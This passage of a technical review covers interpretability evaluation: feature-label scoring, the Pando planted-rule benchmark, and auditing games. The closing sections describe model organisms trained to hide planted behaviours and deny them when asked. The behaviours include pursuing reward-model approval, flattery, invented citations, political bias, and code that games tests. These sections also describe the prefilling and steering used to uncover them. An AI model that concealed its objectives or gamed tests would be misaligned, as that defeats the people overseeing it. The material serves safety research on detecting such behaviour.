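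Suppose that the consumer reads 10 passages on which the feature is active and 10 on which it is inactive. Using the label, it picks 8 of the active passages and 3 of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on the two groups:

½ × (8/10 + 7/10) = 0.75

Another common score is the Matthews correlation, which is the same correlation that Bills and colleagues used, applied to yes-or-no values:

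(8 × 7 − 3 × 2) / √(11 × 9 × 10 × 10) ≈ 0.50

Under the square root, 11 is the number of passages the consumer picked and 9 is the number it left out. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a Matthews correlation of 0.

With only twenty passages, the balanced accuracy for one label in this example has a standard error of about 0.1, so researchers usually report an average over many components. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses 10 active and 10 inactive passages for each of 100 neurons. It reports an average accuracy of 0.866 for a network designed to be interpretable and 0.605 for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well.

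Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Detection would cost $588, fuzzing $676, and simulation between $3,600 and $18,700. As a control, they also gave the consumer random labels. Its median accuracy was then 0.51 in both detection and fuzzing, compared with about 0.75 with the real labels. People's ratings of 81 labels correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

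A label can score well on one test and poorly on another. One feature was active mostly on "is" in explanatory sentences, and its label began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the consumer could recognise a marked "is" as a verb of this kind. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because such verbs occur in all sorts of passages and the label was too vague to show which ones to pick.

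### Labels that fit only some of the text

An explainer that sees only the examples that activate a feature most strongly often writes a label that is too narrow. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples all involved buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. The feature was also active, more weakly, on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. A label written from examples across the whole range of activations scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrow label.

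Examples from the wider range can also lead the explainer to a worse label. For a feature about food and leftovers, the label from top examples scored 0.89 on detection, while the label from the wider range, a vague statement about prepositions and articles, scored 0.54. The wider range gave better labels on average, but a test that used only the strongest passages would not have shown this.

The inactive passages can also make a test too easy. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so random inactive passages rarely contain anything related to the label. A consumer given the label "the word 'stop'" would score very well on a feature for "don't stop", because few of the inactive passages would contain "stop". Paulo and colleagues suggest taking inactive passages from similar features instead, and cite evidence that many labels can't distinguish a feature from its near neighbours.

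Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that looks for mistakes in feature labels. It writes 12 passages that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 matched passages that should not, runs them through the target model, and uses the results to revise the label. One feature's original label described expressions about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature was specific to informal French.

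A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. However, each original label was ranked against up to four revisions. With four revisions, a random ranking would put one of them first 80% of the time. These percentages therefore do not show that revision helps, although the French example shows that it can.

### Features that stay inactive on matching text

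A label can fit every passage on which a feature is active and still overstate what the feature covers. For example, a feature that is active on half of all harmful requests and on nothing else would get the label "harmful requests". That label would do well on detection, because all the active passages match it and hardly any of the random inactive ones do.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a feature was active and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the features tested, 1,347 had an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, and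 23 on at most a fifth.

The new passages may have failed to activate the feature because they were poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals. The raters judged 79% of the passages that did not activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

One known cause is *feature absorption*. Training rewards an SAE for using few features at a time, so a general "maths" feature may stay inactive on algebra if a narrower "algebra" feature is active there. Sensitivity was also lower on average in SAEs with more features. The 6% figure covers only features that were fairly common and stayed active on shortened versions of their examples. Those requirements excluded 79% of the features sampled from this SAE, so the rate among all its features could be quite different.

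### What the feature does to the output

A label for where a feature is active doesn't specify what the feature does there, as with the car features in *Pando*. OpenAI gives the example that a neuron active on full stops could signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help to count sentences.

Output-centred tests change the feature's activation and examine what the target writes. Paulo and colleagues strengthen the feature while the target generates text, then measure how much more probable the label becomes to a language model that has read the result:

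intervention score = average log *p*(label | altered text) − average log *p*(label | normal text)

Intervention scoring compares only changes of equal strength, since a large enough change can make any feature easy to describe by forcing the target model to produce the same few words. Strengthening one feature of Gemma 2 9B produced words related to reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low detection or fuzzing score can therefore mean that the explainer described the text that activates a feature when it should have described the feature's effect on the model's output.

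Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine tests of both ends. Their four measures use an evaluator model, here GPT-4o mini, and the averages below are for neurons in Gemma-2-2B and for SAE features from the same model:

| Measure | Question | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do passages that the evaluator writes from the label activate the feature more than ordinary passages do? | 0.67 | 0.57 |
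| Responsiveness | In real text, is the feature more active on passages that express the concept? | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | Are the strongest activations only on passages that express the concept? | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | Can changing the feature make the target write about the concept? | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUROC − 1|. AUROC is the chance that the feature is more active on a random passage with the concept than on one without it. A score of 0 means the feature's activations don't separate the two kinds of passage, and 1 means they separate them completely. Purity is the share of passages expressing the concept among those that activate the feature above a threshold, averaged over thresholds.

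Faithfulness in *FADE* is narrower than the accuracy of an explanation in general. It depends on how often the target's continuations express the concept when the feature is off (*R₀*) and at the most effective setting (*R*max):

faithfulness = (*R*max − *R₀*) / (1 − *R₀*)

If 5% of continuations express the concept with the feature off and 20% do so at the best setting, the score is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 0.16.

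The pattern of scores can show what is wrong with a label. One feature was labeled "belt" but was active on the phrase "under someone's belt". Passages written about belts did not activate it, so its clarity was low. The real passages that activated it did mention a belt, so its responsiveness and purity were high. A high simulation score does not rule out such problems. When Puri and colleagues selected the top 10% of a set of Llama neurons by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly above the average for the whole set, and purity was lower.

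The faithfulness scores may be low partly because the measure misses features that suppress a concept, and partly because most labels are based on text that activates the feature rather than on the feature's effects. Labels based on the words that a feature promotes scored higher on faithfulness than labels based on activating text (0.29 compared with 0.21), but lower on clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57). In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) try to account for both a feature's causes and its effects by tracing which input tokens caused an activation and which output tokens it influenced, then showing the explainer only those tokens.

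### Random networks and random directions

A network that has learned nothing can still have features that are easy to label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They then had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and take the fuzzing test.

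In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained networks. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, so the same word produced a different input each time. Scores then fell almost to chance.

The labels for the random networks could still be correct. A random network carries information about its input, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on one particular word, and a label naming that word is both true and easy to apply. In trained networks, however, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks were mostly active on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score does not show SAEs finding more in a trained network, not that they find nothing more.

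Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, kept the trained network and varied the directions instead. Shen took SAE features, neurons and random directions from the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it read descriptions of clinical trials, and selected those that best predicted whether a trial would be completed. One language model named each direction, and a second used only the name to classify 20 passages, half of which activated the direction. A name passed if the Matthews correlation was at least 0.7, which allows at most three mistakes in 20. The standard test used the passages that activated the direction most strongly, while a harder test used passages spread evenly from weak to strong activation.

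| Share of names that passed | SAE features | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Harder test | 25% | 7% | 4% |

A consumer that guessed on every passage would pass about once in 800 attempts, so even the names of random directions carried information. The passages that activate an arbitrary direction most strongly often have something in common that a language model can name. Including passages with weaker activations removed most of the random directions' advantage over guessing, but three quarters of the SAE features also failed. On a second task, predicting how many people a trial would enrol, the SAE features again did best, though their lead over neurons in the harder test was not statistically significant.

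Human annotations support the ranking. Experts marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in the eligibility rules of 1,000 trials. Individual SAE features detected 58 of these attributes reasonably well, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons. These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues, because training an SAE finds directions that are easier to label than arbitrary ones, and it can do so even when the network itself is random.

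Shen also counted how many passages written from a feature's name strongly activated that feature, but this count did not separate the three groups. Neurons and random directions are active on almost any text, so 36% to 66% of passages written for a different name also activated them strongly, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE features.

### How much the procedure affects the score

Studies also differ in how they choose their passages. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 active and 50 random passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each, and *Sparse Transformer* used 10. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far such choices change the results. They scored the same features repeatedly while changing the collection of text, the random draw of active examples, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels. Their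 measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

It is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes, and close to 0 if the differences between features are mostly noise. (Estimates can fall slightly below 0.) The results for Pythia-160M were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
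|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that wrote the labels | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the labels | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Changing the collection of text may reveal a real property of a feature, such as being active only on computer code. A new random draw from the same collection should barely change the scores, but it rearranged them almost completely. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped about as much as two random selections would. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with people in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, was the least reliable when only the wording changed.

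The mean detection score was steadier, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. An average over hundreds of features can therefore be informative even when individual scores are not. A researcher who selects a feature for its high score should test it again on new passages.

Differences between three SAE designs accounted for at most 11% of the variance in scores, less than the procedural choices combined. Small score differences between SAEs in separate papers may therefore reflect the procedure rather than the design. This applies less to the gaps Shen reported, which were much larger and came from a single procedure.

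### What a high score supports

A high detection score is evidence only that the label helps this consumer distinguish passages that activate the feature from the inactive passages in the test. Finding the feature in ordinary text is much harder. Suppose the consumer from the worked example, which picked 8 of 10 active passages and 3 of 10 inactive ones, picks passages at the same rates for a feature that is active in one passage out of 1,000. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly pick 80 and wrongly pick 29,970, so only about one pick in 375 would be right.

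Even if the consumer wrongly picked only 1% of inactive passages, more than nine in ten of its picks would be wrong. A test with ten inactive passages can't establish an error rate that low, because a consumer with a true error rate of 5% would still have a 60% chance of making no mistakes on them.

A recognisable label may also not help with a different task, so whether labels help an investigator find a model's hidden behaviour needs its own test. In Shen's main experiment, a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, had to predict the outcomes of clinical trials from their descriptions. Adding the names of the SAE features detected in each description, all of which had passed a naming test, lowered its accuracy by 0.7 points on average, which is within the margin of error. When each name came with the strength and direction of its association with the outcome in past trials, and the model also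 received a summary of how similar trials had ended, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Reversing the direction of the evidence lowered accuracy below the unaided level on all five tasks, though the fall was not statistically significant on one.

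## Predicting planted decision rules, and how much an output can add

A label for one feature describes only a small part of how a model works. *Pando*, the benchmark of small models that decide whether to buy a car, tests whether a tool helps a consumer recover the whole rule behind a target's decisions. Zhong and colleagues wrote the rules, so they can score the consumer's predictions and check which parts of the rule it found.

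### Planting the rules

Each rule is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests in which the result of one test determines the next. A tree of depth 2 might test whether the car is used and then whether it costs less than $50,000, and give a decision for each of the four combinations of answers. A tree of depth *d* uses *d* of the ten fields and ends in 2*ᵈ* outcomes. The researchers chose the fields and decisions at random, but kept the share of "yes" decisions between 40% and 60%.

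They trained 720 targets, 20 for each combination of four depths, three subjects and three kinds of self-explanation. The subjects are buying cars, choosing films and judging whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Each target learned from 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different wordings. It then had to follow its rule more than 95% of the time in a wording it had never seen.

Every consumer sees the same ten randomly drawn inputs for a given target and cannot request others. *pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* explains this choice by noting that some earlier comparisons gave one method far more access to the target than another.

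### Asking the target instead

A tool's gain is weak evidence for looking inside a target if simply asking the target would have revealed the same rule. Zhong and colleagues control for this elicitation confounder by varying what a question to the target can reveal:

- **No explanation.** The training examples contain only the answers "yes" and "no".
- **True explanation.** A correct reason follows each answer, such as "no, because oversight = High".
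- **False explanation.** The answers still follow the planted rule, but the reasons come from a second tree that uses entirely different fields.

*Pando* gets an explanation from the target by starting its reply with its actual answer and the word "because", then letting it write ten more tokens. One group of consumers reads these explanations, while the consumers given a tool's output do not. The main results therefore compare tools with asking the target to explain itself, but do not show how much a tool adds for a consumer that already has the target's explanation.

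*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies how training methods affect such tests, deals with the same problem by checking that simple questioning reveals almost nothing about most of its planted behaviours. *Pando* has the advantage of also including targets that explain themselves, which shows how good a tool must be to compete with asking the target directly.

### Which outputs helped

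The table gives the consumers' accuracy on new inputs. Each figure is an average over 240 targets, with a 90% margin of error of about two points.

| Given to the consumer with the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Target's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
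| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only the two gradient-based tools raised accuracy in all three conditions. Relevance patching, which computes its scores with modified gradients, did best, adding 4.7 points when the targets gave no explanation and 3.7 when they gave false ones. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing mostly stayed within about a point of the baseline, although circuit tracing fell 2.3 points below it on targets with true explanations. Zhong and colleagues tried five ways of choosing which SAE features to show, and none made a clear difference.

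When the target told the truth, asking it raised accuracy by 8.8 points, more than any tool did. When the target gave false reasons, asking lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. That drop is within the margin of error, but the consumers' written rules show that the explanations misled them: the rules wrongly included fields from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Consumers with relevance patching showed no significant bias of this kind. Even some targets trained on bare answers revealed something useful when asked, which may account for the 1.4-point gain in that condition.

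Relevance patching's lead depends on how hard the problem is. In the conditions without true explanations, the lead was about ten points when the consumers had three examples instead of ten. With more examples, they needed the tool less. The lead also varies with the number of fields in the rule. In the no-explanation condition, the baseline was already 94.4% for rules with one field, and relevance patching added 2.2 points. It added about 6.5 points for rules with two or three fields. For rules with four fields, it reached only 60.8%, 3.6 points above the baseline.

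Depth overstates the complexity of some rules, however. Because the decisions are random, both branches of a test sometimes lead to the same result, so the test has no effect. *How to train your model organism* examined 20 car-buying rules at each depth. Ten of the depth-2 rules and two of the depth-3 rules could each be replaced by a rule that uses only one field without changing the decision on any of the 100 inputs.

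The gain also varied with the wording used in training. On car-buying targets without explanations, relevance patching beat the baseline by 6.3 points in the main experiment. The lead was 5.2 points for targets that learned from lists of fields and values, and 2.2 points for targets whose training and test inputs had the same wording. Each figure comes from only about 80 targets, so the differences could be partly noise.

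Results for single targets vary even more. *How to train your model organism* gave the same consumer the same relevance-patching scores five times for one depth-3 target. The consumer wrote five rules, none of them correct, with accuracies from 47% to 87%.

### Finding the fields without the rule

Accuracy gives an incomplete picture of what the consumer learned, because a rule can name the right fields and still make many wrong predictions. Zhong and colleagues therefore also compare the fields in the consumer's rule with the fields that affect the target's answers. *Precision* is the share of named fields that matter, and *recall* is the share of fields that matter that the consumer named. The field F1 score combines them:

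F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One planted rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. In a run with a later version of the tools, GPT-5.1 wrote that the target buys a car only if it is white and has front-wheel drive. Colour and drivetrain are both in the planted rule, so precision is 1. GPT-5.1's rule leaves out horsepower, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. It correctly predicted 75% of the target's other answers.

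In the no-explanation condition, relevance patching raised average F1 by 16.8 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, and accuracy by 4.7 points. For rules with four fields, F1 rose by 22.7 points and accuracy by 3.6.

The gap exists because an importance score identifies a field but not the cut-off value or the decision on each side of it, so the consumer has to work those out from the examples. A depth-4 tree has 16 outcomes, so ten examples leave at least six unseen. The consumer also doesn't always use what the tool provides. In the run where it missed horsepower, the tool had ranked that field second out of ten.

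### What the tools' scores respond to

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues reduced each tool's output to one number per field. For gradients, the number was the field's importance score; for the logit lens, the score of the field's name as a candidate word; and for SAEs, the total activation of features whose labels mention the field. They then measured how much of the variation in these numbers depends on which field it is, on its value, and on whether the planted rule uses it. The analysis covers the five fields with two possible values, such as new or used, in 80 car-buying targets.

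| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by strength and rarity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Across all ten fields, the logit lens gave the word "price" an average score of −1.7 in targets whose rule ignores price and −0.9 in targets whose rule uses it. For "brand", the averages were −9.9 and −9.5. A consumer that compared the two words' scores would conclude that price matters more than brand in almost every target.

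A second analysis measured how well the numbers separate fields that the rule uses from fields it ignores. The AUROC, averaged over all ten fields, was 0.90 for relevance patching and 0.85 for plain gradients. It was about 0.5, no better than guessing, for the logit lens and every kind of SAE output.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unsuccessful tools represent the task the target is reading about, while gradients track the decision it makes. For SAEs, this conclusion depends on the labels as well as the features, because a feature could respond to a field's role in the decision but have a label that describes something else. The labels of the features that most influenced the answer almost never mentioned a car field. The analysis therefore shows that labelled SAE features gave the consumer little useful information about the decision, but it does not show whether the features themselves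 contained that information.

### The most that an output can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any output could help a perfect reader. The limit uses the following symbols:

- *D* is the set of ten examples with the target's answers.
- *S* is the target's own explanation, if the reader has one.
- *W* is the tool's output.
- *X* is a new input, and *Y* is the target's answer to it.
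- *A*(*D*, *S*) is the highest accuracy that any reader could reach when predicting *Y* from *D*, *S* and *X*. This reader has unlimited computing power and knows how the researchers drew the rules. *A*(*D*, *S*, *W*) is the same quantity when the reader also has the tool's output.

The limit is:

0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *S*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *S*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *S*, *X*))

*I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *S*, *X*) is the *mutual information* between the answer and the tool's output, given everything else the reader has. It measures how much the output reduces the reader's uncertainty about the answer, on average. The unit is the nat. A fair coin flip has ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of uncertainty.

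The difference can't be negative, because a perfect reader can ignore an output that doesn't help. The upper limit follows in four steps:

1. Suppose the reader gives "yes" a probability of *p* before seeing the tool's output and *q* afterwards. It always chooses the likelier answer, so its chance of being right goes from ½ + |*p* − ½| to ½ + |*q* − ½|.
2. The gain is therefore at most |*q* − *p*|, the distance that the probability moved.
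3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(*K*/2), where *K* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).
4. The average of *K* over all cases is the mutual information, and an average of square roots is never greater than the square root of the average.

If an output raises the best achievable accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, then 0.047 ≤ √(*I*/2), so the output must supply at least 2 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0044 nats about each answer. This is less than 1% of the uncertainty in a fair coin flip, so the requirement is easy to meet.

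More information does not always improve accuracy. A reader might be 90% sure of "yes" before seeing the tool's output, which then moves this to 99% half of the time and to 81% the other half. The output supplies about 0.054 nats, 12 times as much as in the previous example. But the reader still answers "yes" every time, so its accuracy stays at 90%.

The limit is most informative when the mutual information is zero, which is the elicitation confounder in mathematical form. If the reader already has a complete and true explanation from the target, no output can add information about the answers or raise the best achievable accuracy.

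The 4.7 points that relevance patching added in the experiment are a different quantity, because they measure how much two particular language models gained. Those models might have made poor use of the ten examples. If so, a tool could help them without adding anything that a perfect reader could not get from those examples.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Unlike the perfect reader, real consumers can do worse with an output than without it, because they may not ignore misleading or distracting text. They can also benefit from an output that only restates information they already have.

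Mutual information can't describe the second case, because no calculation on a piece of data can increase its mutual information with anything else (the data processing inequality). *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is nearly useless to anyone else.

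Their alternative, *V-information*, measures what a limited set of readers can use. Call the set *V*. Each reader *f* in it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any reader in the set achieves:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the minimum, over all *f* in *V*, of the average of −ln *f*(*Y* | *X*)

The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the readers receive *X*:

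*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller set, the two can differ greatly. Suppose a target buys a car if it is used or a BMW but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Suppose also that the readers in *V* can only add up a weight for each fact and convert the total into a probability. By this measure, none of them does better than giving every car a 50% chance, so the two facts contain no usable information for them.

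Adding a third fact, whether exactly one of the first two is true, leaves the mutual information unchanged because this fact follows from the other two. But the readers can now predict every answer, and the usable information rises from zero to 0.69 nats. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related argument that a fixed calculation can also create information for observers with limited computing time.

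V-information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require the set to include readers that ignore their input. The best reader in the set therefore does at least as well on average with extra input as without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the value can still be negative on a single case. A test with a fixed consumer has only one reader, so even its average uplift can be negative.

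Uplift corresponds most closely to a version of this measure that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed for studying what a network's activations contain. They give the baseline information to the reader in both conditions:

*I*ᵥ(*W* → *Y* | *D*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *D*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *D*, *W*)

Their reason is that an output can be valuable even if it is poor on its own. For example, a dataset might record a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't settle it. Most words settle it, so a reader with only this dataset would do worse than a reader with only the words, but a reader with both would do better than a reader with either alone. *Pando* applies the same principle by showing every consumer the ten examples, whatever else it receives.

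*Pando* also estimates how much information those examples contain. A program with no language model and no access to the target's internals generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten examples, and has the remaining trees vote on each new input. It scored 77.1% in the no-explanation condition, 2.1 points above the language models' baseline. It scored 78.5% in the false-explanation condition, almost the same as the consumers with relevance patching (78.7%).

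The program has an advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which GPT-5.1 does not know. Still, its scores show that the examples supported better predictions than the baseline consumers made. Some of the uplift from relevance patching may therefore come from reducing the number of fields GPT-5.1 has to consider, which helps it use the examples. The text accompanying the gradient scores also includes the advice that fields with higher scores are more likely to be in the rule. This advice could help the consumer even though it is the same for every target.

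The field scores are better evidence that relevance patching adds new information. Tree voting had an F1 of 68.0% in the no-explanation condition, about ten points below the consumers with relevance patching. The AUROC of 0.90 also comes directly from the tool's numbers, so it doesn't depend on how well a consumer reasons.

### An automated search for better tools

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could improve on these tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, produced 78 versions over about 25.5 hours for roughly $600. It developed them on car-buying targets without explanations, starting from a combination of plain gradients and the target's own continuations.

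| Accuracy | Relevance patching | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanation | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Other subjects, no explanation | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| All subjects, false explanation | 78.7% | 79.5% |

These differences are within the margins of error. Field F1 rose more, by 4.9, 3.0 and 1.9 points. The agent discarded more than 45 other attempts, including some that used SAE features, attention weights and probes of the target's activations.

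One of the successful changes illustrates usable information. For the fields with the highest gradient scores, the agent's program finds the cut-off that best separates the ten examples and lists the resulting rules. For one target, the list began with "mpg <= 32", which fitted all ten examples, then "year <= 2009", which fitted eight. A perfect reader could have worked out the list from the examples and scores. Yet the first version to include such a list was also the first to beat relevance patching in the agent's trials on 40 targets.

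The agent also changed the instructions for the consumer, GPT-5.1. It rewrote them as five steps, then gained another 0.6 points by telling the model to start with a simple rule. The final version's lead therefore reflects both better outputs and better instructions, so it doesn't measure uplift in the strict sense. The benchmark's maker takes the modest result as mild evidence that large gains on *Pando* will require better methods rather than better prompts.

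### Small targets and tidy inputs

The targets have about two billion parameters, and their inputs list ten named properties. Each property corresponds to particular words, so a tool that scores words can easily score each property. A model that based its decisions on something less explicit, such as whether a user seems trustworthy, would have no such list to rank. *Pando* therefore treats its negative results as more reliable than its positive ones and recommends using the benchmark as a sanity check. A tool that can't beat the baseline under these conditions is probably not ready for real audits.

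The negative results also have limits. The researchers used SAEs and circuit-tracing components built for the original Gemma model without adapting them to the 720 targets, partly because of the cost. Features learned from the original model may miss what the later training added. Mixing general text into the targets' training, to keep them closer to the original model, did not make the tools more useful.

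The training also damaged the targets. *How to train your model organism* found that the 80 released targets it examined, all trained on bare answers, scored about 14% lower than the original model on a conversation test. Their step-by-step solutions to maths problems were also easy to tell apart from the original's. When the researchers installed the same rules more gently, by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the targets recovered much of this quality. The logit lens tended to improve most on the targets whose general abilities recovered most. SAE features showed no such reliable relationship.

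## Investigating models with hidden behaviours

The consumer in *Pando* has to work out which of ten named fields a target uses. Someone checking a new model for problems has no such list, and *auditing games* test tools under this harder condition. Researchers train a target to behave in a particular way and to deny it when asked. An investigator who doesn't know the behaviour then questions and examines the target and reports what it seems to be hiding. The target is a *model organism*, a model with a deliberately planted behaviour, so researchers can check whether the report is correct. The score is how often investigators find the behaviour.

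### From human teams to agents

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) proposed these games, with teams of people as the investigators. The target model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a model's replies during training. Three of the four teams discovered this objective, using techniques that included inspecting SAE features.

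People can't replay a game once they know the answer, they differ in skill, and few have the expertise to take part. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent to replace them. The agent can chat with the target model, search that model's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the target recommends bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the target.

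A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to finding the aim. But the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same game, so these rates may not hold for other targets. The agents also failed in ways that people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

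### Guessing a secret from one reply

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, kept only the last step of the investigation. Their investigator reads one prompt, the target's reply and a tool's output, then guesses the secret. One kind of target hints at a word that it never says. Another obeys an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The third answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing. The investigators are smaller models than their targets, to imitate a future in which people must check systems more capable than any model they can trust to do the checking.

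On ordinary prompts, outputs from the logit lens and SAEs improved the investigator's guesses in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the investigator the same kind of output from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This output did not help and sometimes misled the investigator, except in the Base64 test, where the original model could already decode some of the instructions. The improvement therefore came from what the tools extracted from the secret-keeping models, not from the extra text.

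The tools helped less on prompts that demanded the secret outright. The most effective technique on these prompts was *prefilling*, in which the investigator writes the start of the target's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the target continues it. Prefilling and a related technique, in which the target writes the user's next message, led to correct guesses more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The white-box tools were at a particular disadvantage because a model can refuse a question without using its secret, and its activations may then contain no sign of it.

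### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench*, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, tests many more tools on a wider range of behaviours. Every target is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and answering impossible programming problems with code that just returns the answers the tests expect.

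To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some target models on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when asked, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on 9%.

A second round of training taught the targets to conceal the behaviour. One version used supervised training on replies that another model had rewritten to remove any confession. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalised the original confessions and produced the more secretive models. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 targets.

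The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the target and has one additional tool in every condition except the baseline. A language model judges whether any of the investigator's ten guesses describes the planted behaviour. With 16 runs per target, each tool's overall success rate is based on 896 investigations.

The black-box tools are prefilling, writing the user's messages, and *text completion*, in which the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each also has a *scaffolded* version, in which the agent gives an optional hint, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives all of the target's responses at once. Another tool gives the agent summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated tester, has already had with the target.

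Three of the white-box tools (SAE features, the logit lens and an activation oracle) return readings from the same 50 generic prompts. The other two use *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the target's activations while it generates text. One vector is meant to make the target more honest, and the other to imitate the effect of a prefilled confession.

### Which tools helped

| What the investigator had | Behaviour found |
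|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and any of these three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

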